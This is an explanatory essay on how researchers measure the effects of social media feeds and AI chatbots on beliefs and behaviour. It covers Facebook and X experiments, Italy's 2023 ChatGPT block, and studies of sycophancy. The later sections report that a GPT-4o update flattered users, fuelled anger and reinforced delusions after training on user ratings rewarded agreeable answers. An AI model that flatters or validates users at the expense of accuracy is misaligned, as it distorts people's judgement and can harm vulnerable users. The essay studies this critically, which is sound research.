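The 0.75 is invented, but one large experiment suggests that influence through friends can exceed the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a 2010 trial in which Facebook randomized messages encouraging 61 million users to vote. About 60,000 more people voted because they received a message, and another 280,000 because a friend did, so the total effect was 5.7 times the direct one. The researchers could estimate the effect on friends because they also compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who didn't. However, the influence passed only between close friends, and persuading a friend to vote is probably easier than changing the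 friend's opinions.

### Publishers, politicians and people without an account

Nyhan and colleagues studied about one in every 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. That is too few people for any newspaper to rewrite its headlines or any candidate to change a campaign. If Facebook changed the feed for everyone, many would, because posts that had reached millions of people would no longer do so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that measured a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their uncivil tweets received. In a small trial, both groups still read the same politicians, so comparing the groups can't detect this kind of effect.

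The experiments also leave out people who don't use the platforms, because the researchers recruited only users. If Facebook makes politicians ruder, someone without an account will still hear them on television. The participants weren't typical users either. In the chronological-feed trial, the group that kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user, according to Scimex.

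These adjustments don't always make the full effect larger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss community notes, the corrections that users can attach to misleading posts on X. In trials, notes reduced sharing, but a model of how posts spread predicted that they would hardly change what people see, because posts from influential accounts spread widely before a note appears. Later observations supported the prediction.

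### When a medium arrives in one place before another

Researchers can fill some of these gaps when a medium reaches whole communities at different times. Fox News, a conservative cable channel, started in 1996 and had reached only about 20% of US towns by the 2000 election. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared how the Republican vote share changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections across 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where it was available.

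This estimate covers up to four years and includes people who never watched Fox News but talked to neighbours who did. It leaves out any effect the channel had on national politics, because a senator who changed his message to please Fox viewers changed it for every town. It also depends on the assumption that cable companies did not pick towns that were already turning Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that the choice was largely arbitrary once they account for other differences between the towns.

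Facebook spread in a similar way, opening to one group of colleges after another starting in 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this rollout in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) and found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their college. The students were new users, and their friends joined at about the same time, so the study avoids two of the main weaknesses of the deactivation trials. In this case, both designs found effects in the same direction. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a report on a trial during the 2022 French election, pools several deactivation experiments and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations.

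The designs give more conflicting results for political outcomes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that studies using differences in local access to the internet or social media fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, lower trust, and more polarization or support for populists. Such studies capture more of what happens in a community, but their assumptions are harder to check. Places that got fast internet early may differ in other ways, and fast internet brings more than social media. These studies also estimate the effect of a whole medium, so a company can't use them to work out which of its decisions to change.

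### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested a single decision, whether to show users an algorithmic or a chronological feed. X let its users choose between the two, so the researchers could run the experiment without its cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished the study had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The assignment switched the algorithm on for some participants, switched it off for others, and left the rest on the feed they already used.

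Switching it on made people's opinions about policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations overall (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no significant effect. The table gives three of the individual results in percentage points.

| Opinion | Effect of switching on (95% interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
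| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

The fact that only one direction is statistically significant doesn't show that the two directions differ. If the algorithm's effect were fully reversible and the same for everyone, switching it off would change each number by as much as switching it on, with the opposite sign. The published intervals and p-values imply that the results differ from that pattern by about 2.4 standard errors for policy priorities, 2.0 for Zelensky and 1.6 for the investigations. This is reasonable evidence of an asymmetry, but weaker than the contrast between the two columns suggests, especially since Gauthier and colleagues selected these outcomes to illustrate their main results.

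Their explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts. Participants who had it switched on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. According to University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, people continue to follow such accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed, so their chronological feed still differs from what it would have been without the algorithm. If this is right, Guess and colleagues could have found no effect of switching off Facebook's algorithm even if it had already changed people's opinions.

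But Gauthier and colleagues randomized only the feed people used during the study, not the one they had used before. People who had already switched from the default to the chronological feed may care more about what they read, or may have seen less conservative content, so that their opinions could shift more. The asymmetry could then reflect differences between the two groups rather than lasting effects of the algorithm. To separate these explanations, researchers could take people who use the chronological feed, switch the algorithm on for a random half of them, then switch it off and see whether their opinions return to what they were.

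Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty. The experiment provides little evidence about why the algorithm favours conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, so his purchase can't be the whole explanation.

### Perhaps the effects are just small

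Critics of the Meta trials can explain away almost any null result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that even if deactivation had no effect on votes, Facebook could still have shaped those votes over many years. That is true, but if no trial result could count against a large effect, a null result can't count in favour of one either, so evidence for large effects has to come from other sources.

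There are also good reasons to expect small effects. For the median Facebook user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%, and people hear about politics from many other sources. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another of the 2020 experiments, which removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* connects such findings to a "minimal effects" tradition in communication research. Affective polarization was rising decades before Facebook existed, so something else must have caused at least the early part of the trend.

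Spillovers don't necessarily make the effects large. If friends multiplied an effect of 0.03 standard deviations by four, as in the example above, the result would be 0.12, which is noticeable but would hardly transform American politics.

Short trials can also find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that used an LLM to move posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down the feed. The reranking changed how people felt about the other party, whereas Nyhan and colleagues had found no such change when they reduced like-minded content in general. Perhaps they changed the wrong feature of the feed, in which case their result is better evidence about that feature than about feeds as a whole.

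UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article on the collaboration's latest paper, reports that removing content from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods did not measurably change anyone's beliefs. The researcher who wrote the article calls the study the most rigorous on this question but worries that platforms will use it to clear themselves of responsibility. The trials don't justify that, because they are strong evidence against large, quick effects of the tested changes on existing users during one election, but only weak evidence about what years of social media have done to a country.

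### A similar trial with a chatbot

An AI company could randomize its users in the same way, and the treated group would have fewer ways to influence the control group. Chatbot conversations are private, so there is no shared feed where the control group would see the treated group's posts. Influence could still pass between the groups when users talk to each other or read text that others wrote with the model.

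It is harder to know what people saw in private chats with a model than in a feed. Meta could count how many posts in each feed came from like-minded sources, and Bagchi and colleagues could check a claim about the algorithm against a dataset of links people had shared. Nobody outside the AI company can do this for chats unless users share them. The company can measure exposure, but it would have to classify the model's answers in millions of conversations, and two users who ask about immigration may get quite different replies.

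Rapid version changes are a bigger problem for chatbot trials than they were for Meta's experiments. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate the 2020 experiments, because Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, two years before the first results came out. Chatbot companies replace models in less time than that. In a three-month trial, a company would have to keep both versions fixed for the participants, or the control condition could change as Facebook's did. Even then, the result might apply to a model that hardly anyone still uses. The result would stay useful for longer if the trial changed one specific choice, such as whether the model hedges on moral questions, because developers of later models face the same choice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend this kind of test for social media.

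About half of American adults had not used a chatbot by early 2026, so a trial could still randomize people's first months with one and measure the effect of starting to use it. Meta's team had mostly lost that opportunity with Facebook. A staggered rollout is harder to find, since ChatGPT became available in much of the world at the same time. Researchers have instead looked at places that lost access, as Italy did for a few weeks in 2023.

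## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT as a natural experiment

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after it came out, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing masses of personal data to train its models. OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy on 31 March and restored it on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns.

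Italians officially lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, while the French and the Spanish kept it. Italy's data protection authority acted on privacy grounds, not because of ChatGPT's effects on Italians' work or opinions. That makes the block close to a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, add that a sudden loss is easier to study than gradual adoption, because people who adopt a tool early may already be more skilled or motivated.

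### Subtracting France from Italy

Researchers studied the block with a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose we count how many pieces of code the average programmer publishes each week.

| | Before the block | During the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| France | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Italy minus France | −2 | −4 | −2 |

Comparing Italy with itself gives an effect of −1, but this ignores whatever else changed that spring. Comparing the two countries during the block gives −4, but half of that gap existed before. Difference-in-differences takes the change in Italy and subtracts the change in France:

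(9 − 10) − (13 − 12) = −2.

French output rose by 1, so we assume that Italian output would also have risen by 1, to 11, without the block. It was actually 9.

The comparison only works if the two countries, whatever their starting levels, would otherwise have moved in parallel. Easter fell on 9 April that year, and if Italians take longer Easter holidays than the French, Italian output would have fallen relative to French output even without the block. If Italian output would have stayed at 10 instead of rising to 11, the true effect is −1 and the method overstates it by a factor of two. Nobody can observe Italy in April 2023 without the block, so researchers check whether the countries moved together beforehand. This helps but is not conclusive.

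### What happened to programmers

The studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records every public action with a timestamp. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023) that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% for two business days.

That figure covers only releases, which are versions of a program that developers publish for others to download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a given day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. Given the standard error, the relative fall could have been anywhere from 9% to 91%. These users' total activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation.

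The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four workdays before the block and the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output, except that Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot, but say that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

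Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks it lasted, and four weeks after it. The table gives their estimates for Italy relative to the period before the block. The approximate 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | During the block | After access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | −6.4% (−10 to −2) | −0.7% (−6 to +5) |
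| Reviews, issue reports and discussions | −2.8% (−9 to +4) | +9.6% (0 to +20) |
| Use of new programming languages | −8.4% (−17 to +1) | +1.3% (−9 to +12) |

The fall in code contributions is the best-supported of these results, but its size depends somewhat on the baseline. Relative to the other two countries, Italians' output was about 6% higher in early February than in the last week before the block. Bonabi and colleagues note that none of the weekly differences before the block is statistically significant, but their weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4% instead of 6.4% if the baseline is only the last four weeks before the block. But output recovered once ChatGPT came back, which a continuing downward drift wouldn't explain.

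They also conclude that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing by 9.6%, but this doesn't follow from their results. Italians had ChatGPT both before and after the block, so access alone can't explain why they reviewed and discussed more code in May than in March. If access had such an effect, knowledge sharing should have clearly dropped during the block.

The two research groups also disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less during the block, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users produced more. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that a few days are too short to show the real effect, but they estimate that output across all users fell 7.9% in the first week alone, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in almost the same days. The groups used different comparison countries, measures of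 output and definitions of a beginner, and any of these might contribute to the disagreement. It is still unclear whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt inexperienced programmers.

All of these outcomes measure people's work, not their beliefs. Using a new programming language comes closest to measuring learning, but someone can publish a project in a new language with ChatGPT's help and understand very little of it.

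### Did ChatGPT polarize Reddit?

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, used difference-in-differences to study political speech. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, and compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after. Their comparison group was the same forum in the same months one year earlier. They didn't use the Italian block or compare countries.

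They scored every comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on whether Democrats or Republicans had used its phrases more in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They then classified each author by the average score of their comments from June through November 2021. They estimate that ChatGPT's release made liberal-leaning authors' comments 0.0030 points more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments 0.0026 points more conservative.

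Their published coefficients also show how each group's average moved, relative to autumn 2021:

| Authors | Sept–Nov 2021 | Dec 2021–Feb 2022 | Sept–Nov 2022 | Dec 2022–Feb 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative-leaning | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

When ChatGPT came out, liberal-leaning authors moved by only −0.0001 and conservative-leaning authors by only −0.0003. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a deviation from the 2021 pattern, not an absolute divergence, but their headline claim that ChatGPT intensified polarization suggests much more than that.

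The movement in the comparison year may not reflect any political change either. Someone who happens to use several liberal phrases in a few months gets classified as liberal-leaning, but their later comments will tend to look more average (regression to the mean). The months used to classify authors include all of autumn 2021, which is the "before" period of the comparison year. We should therefore expect both groups to drift towards the centre that winter, but not again a year later, even without ChatGPT.

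This explanation also fits the finding that the estimated effect is about four times as large among less active authors, whose averages rest on fewer comments and so contain more chance variation. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to less active authors relying more on ChatGPT. They could test the two explanations by classifying authors using only comments from June to August 2021, which belong to neither period they compare.

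Their evidence on hostility is somewhat better, because comments did become less hostile after November 2022, by about 0.03 standard deviations. But the US midterm elections took place on 8 November, within the "before" period, and 2021 had no equivalent. People may argue more angrily during a campaign. Wang and colleagues found that even comments their software classed as human-written became less hostile, and suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, but a forum that calmed down after the election would show the same pattern.

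They also propose a mechanism that would involve a value choice, namely sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. In their data, replies that look AI-written lean further towards the politics of the post they answer than other replies do. But they labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, so that share would be the same however many people had used ChatGPT. These comments are also longer than the others, which gives them more room to repeat a thread's partisan phrases.

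The study provides weak evidence that ChatGPT made the forum more civil, and very little evidence that it made the forum more polarized. Wang and colleagues stress that their data show changes in what people posted, not in what they believed.

### Could a block reveal a change in beliefs?

A researcher could have surveyed Italians and people in neighbouring countries about, say, their moral certainty before, during and after the block, but this probably would have failed for several reasons.

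Many Italians may have kept using ChatGPT during the block. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's search index on the first working day of the block. Google scales this index separately for each country and period, so the rise doesn't measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed. These figures show that people tried to get around the block, but not how many ChatGPT users succeeded.

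Most Italians also had no ChatGPT habit to lose. The average change in a population is roughly

share who used it × share of users who lost it × effect on those who lost it.

Suppose 10% of Italian adults used ChatGPT, 70% of them lost access during the block, and losing access moved their opinions by 3 points on a 100-point scale. The national average would then move by 0.1 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.21 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, surveying separate samples of 1,000 people in Italy and a comparison country, before and during the block, would give an estimate of the effect with a standard error of about 1.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need more than 400,000 people in each survey. Following the same ChatGPT users over time would require far fewer people, but researchers would have had to recruit them before the block, which hardly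 anyone expected.

Four weeks is also a short time for beliefs to change. Programmers notice a missing tool the same morning, but someone who became less sure about euthanasia while talking to ChatGPT in February probably won't become sure again by April. The Facebook deactivation trials had the same problem.

During the block, ChatGPT could also influence Italians indirectly, through English articles and posts that people elsewhere had written with it. A comparison with France would miss this influence because people in both countries could read the same texts.

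Longer blocks exist, but in countries that make poor comparisons. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries without access to ChatGPT. Difference-in-differences can account for Russians and Finns holding different views to begin with, but not for the war and tighter censorship that have changed Russian public opinion in the same years. Countries without ChatGPT may also have other chatbots, as China does from its own companies.

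An outage of a few hours could show whether people's emails become less uniform without ChatGPT, but it is far too short to change their values. An age limit would last longer, and researchers could compare teenagers just below it with those just above it, if companies enforced it well.

Access also doesn't guarantee exposure. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a 2019 experiment in which the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave randomly chosen internet users in China tools to get around censorship. Access alone did not increase the users' demand for uncensored information. Their knowledge and political beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to use it. An experiment with access can therefore detect changes in belief, but this one probably did so because the researchers chose who got access and made sure that people used it.

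### Having ChatGPT and having its values

Even a year-long block that nobody could evade would reveal the effect of having ChatGPT, not the effect of the values OpenAI built into it. In the earlier example, Ana's moral certainty was 3 with the hedging model, 5 with the direct version and 2 with no AI. Blocking the hedging model would reveal only the difference between 3 and 2, not that the decision to make it hedge lowered her certainty by two points.

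To get the effect of that decision from access alone, we would need to know the effect of both versions:

(3 − 2) − (5 − 2) = −2.

A block provides only the first bracket, because it removes only the version people were using. In principle, a later block of a more direct model could provide the second, but that model would also differ from the earlier one in knowledge, speed and many other ways.

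The same limit applies to the studies of programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's clear and confident delivery can make its errors harder to notice. How confident a model sounds is partly a value choice, and if they are right, a more hesitant ChatGPT might have served beginners better. But the block removed everything ChatGPT did, including writing and explaining code, so researchers can't use it to isolate the effect of ChatGPT's confidence.

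### A change that reaches some users first

A more informative event would change one behaviour of a model for some users before others. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to hedge less on moral questions. It releases the change in Spanish in March and in Italian in May, because its Italian safety tests aren't ready. Spanish-speaking and Italian-speaking users both have the chatbot throughout, so a difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups would estimate the effect of less hedging during those two months.

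If the company started with Spanish because Spanish speakers had complained about hedging, they may already have been losing patience with moral uncertainty, and the two groups would not have moved in parallel even without the change. A delay for technical reasons would make this problem much less likely. The company would also have to change nothing else.

Releasing the change by country would work similarly, although a VPN might again let people switch groups. Releasing it to paying customers first is riskier because some people might upgrade to get more direct answers. Paying customers also differ from free users, but that is acceptable if both groups' opinions would have followed the same trend without the change. Releasing it in one language before another is probably the best of these options, because few people would switch languages to get a different moral tone. This comparison would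 still miss some of the effect if bilingual users read answers in both languages.

To study how a change to a model affects people's opinions, outsiders would need to know what the company changed, for whom and when, and have opinion data from before the change. A company could help by publishing a dated record of changes to its models' behaviour. It would still be hard to study an update that a company withdraws from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, because no group keeps the update for comparison.

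## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI was in a much better position than outsiders to study its April 2025 update, because it had run an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product on live users, with a small number of users before the release. For a short time, one group of ordinary ChatGPT users talked to a version of GPT-4o that agreed with people much more readily than the version the other group used.

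OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update at full strength for only two or three days.

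### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the flattery was not company policy. It seems to have resulted from a decision about training. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

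To see how this can happen, suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on ratings, an answer's total score is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
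| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In a hypothetical case, two changes each move a fifth of the weight to a signal that favours agreeable answers. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not said how it weighted its signals.

OpenAI's explanation resembles the one Juzek and Ward proposed for "delve", except that the feedback came from users instead of paid raters, and the company itself identified the likely cause. This case is therefore better evidence that a particular decision changed a model's behaviour. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a test that removed only the new signal.

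### Why the A/B test favoured the update

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and patterns of use. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it on these measures. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, employees who talk to each new model before its release, said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and now calls this the wrong decision.

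The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reports some details that OpenAI's posts leave out. Employees called the new version HH, and four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it every day than to the other candidates. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. These details come mostly from anonymous sources, but they fit OpenAI's own account.

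The good ratings in the A/B test are weaker evidence of better answers than they seem, because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings as one of the rewards in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would get good ratings whether or not its answers had improved.

Users also rate responses too early. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can press thumbs-up within seconds but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Daily return rates cover a longer period, but they don't show whether people return because a chatbot is useful or because they enjoy being flattered.

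### What the episode could prove about beliefs

The episode offered several things that researchers studying influence on beliefs usually lack. The A/B test assigned users at random, which rules out self-selection. OpenAI also knew exactly when it changed the model and when it reverted it, and had records of users' questions and the model's answers. Outsiders who study Facebook or podcasts have to guess at much of this.

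But the listed measures don't include users' beliefs. A user who gave HH a thumbs-up after a conversation about a quarrel with her sister may have become more convinced that she was right, or may just have enjoyed the reply. The full release was also very short. Because the update changed several things at once, researchers could not credit even a clear effect to the thumbs signal alone.

The version OpenAI used for comparison is another problem. After withdrawing HH, the company went back to a version from late March that employees called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. If OpenAI had compared the beliefs of people using HH with those of people using GG, it would have learned only the effect of HH's extra flattery. It could have found no difference even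 if both versions were making people far too sure of themselves.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases are spread over a much longer period than the few days when the April update was live, so most of them must have involved other versions and can't be blamed on the update. A transcript can show that a model encouraged a delusion, which is bad in itself, but it can't show whether the person would have become deluded anyway.

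Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With so many users, some would show such signs even if ChatGPT had no effect on mental health. OpenAI also took the sample after making GPT-5 the default model in August, so the estimate provides little evidence about GPT-4o.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison either. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, with another AI model playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested each model in the ChatGPT interface and through the API, the connection that software developers and most researchers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as it did in ChatGPT. When they tested the same API model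 again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A researcher who used the API in late April 2025 might therefore have tested a model that behaved quite differently from the one users were seeing.

In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's choices influence this behaviour. That seems right, although the models differ in many other ways.

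### Randomly assigned flattery

The best outside evidence on what flattery does to people's judgment is about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by testing how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On everyday requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time. The models' rate was an average of 48 percentage points higher, on the most natural reading of the results.

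Cheng and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and picked only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. A second group of humans would also have cleared a few of these people, but Cheng and colleagues say the result holds when they use other human judges.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

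The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the flattering version than with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to apologise or make changes | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
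| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but flattery influenced their view of the conflict about as much in both cases.

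The last two rows of the table help explain OpenAI's A/B test. People rated the flattering model higher and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less inclined to repair their relationships. A company that compared these two models by ratings and return visits would choose the flattering one.

It is harder to say how much of the difference in beliefs came from flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the comparison model to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is a strong stance of its own. The published results for real conflicts imply that people's average rating of how far they were in the right was about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after disapproval. Flattery caused the whole difference if people would have answered 4.2 without talking to anyone,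 and disapproval caused it if they would have answered 5.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The flattering model in the third experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as ordinary commercial models do, and the flattering replies in the other two came from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024. So the experiments compared ordinary sycophancy with disapproval, whereas the April update replaced ordinary sycophancy with an extreme form. The effect of that change could be much smaller than one point. The experiments also measured people's judgments right after a single exchange, so they don't show whether those judgments lasted.

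*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that OpenAI could have made, because it tests a chatbot with its default behaviour and a more sycophantic version against a control group. Chats with the default version moved people who leaned either way towards the middle, by 0.09 to 0.14 points on the study's scale. Chats with the more sycophantic version had no clear effect, so its users stayed about as far apart as the control group. Sycophancy did harm here by removing a benefit of the default chatbot, and comparing the sycophantic version only with the control group would not have shown this.

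Default behaviour can also be a problem in itself. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a chatbot. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. The paper proposes that a sycophantic chatbot supplies evidence that fits what the user already thinks. For example, if the rule is "any increasing numbers" and a user guesses "increasing even numbers", a chatbot that keeps offering examples like 4, 8, 10 will make the user surer of the wrong guess, because every example fits the rule. The user may be reasoning sensibly, but mistakenly treats the examples as a fair sample when the chatbot selected them to match the guess.

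*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) has the advantage of measuring beliefs before and after the conversation. Novices worked on problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and those who used the less sycophantic one more often moved from wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. However, the significance test treats 576 answers as independent, although each participant gave several, so the published p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence.

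### What 1.5 million Claude conversations can show

All of these experiments put people into situations that researchers had designed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the paper's researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders can't see. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" someone, meaning give them false beliefs or lead them to judgments and actions that don't fit their own values.

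To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Risk | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
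| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each risk were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which were rated at least moderate for one of the risks. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by sycophantically agreeing with what they already thought. It rarely invented false information.

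These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who wrote that Claude had opened their eyes and then acted on a conspiracy theory. They found signs of distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't come back to tell it. That is plausible, but errors could also inflate the figures. Someone who thanks Claude for confirming that their neighbours are spying on them may have been just as convinced before the conversation.

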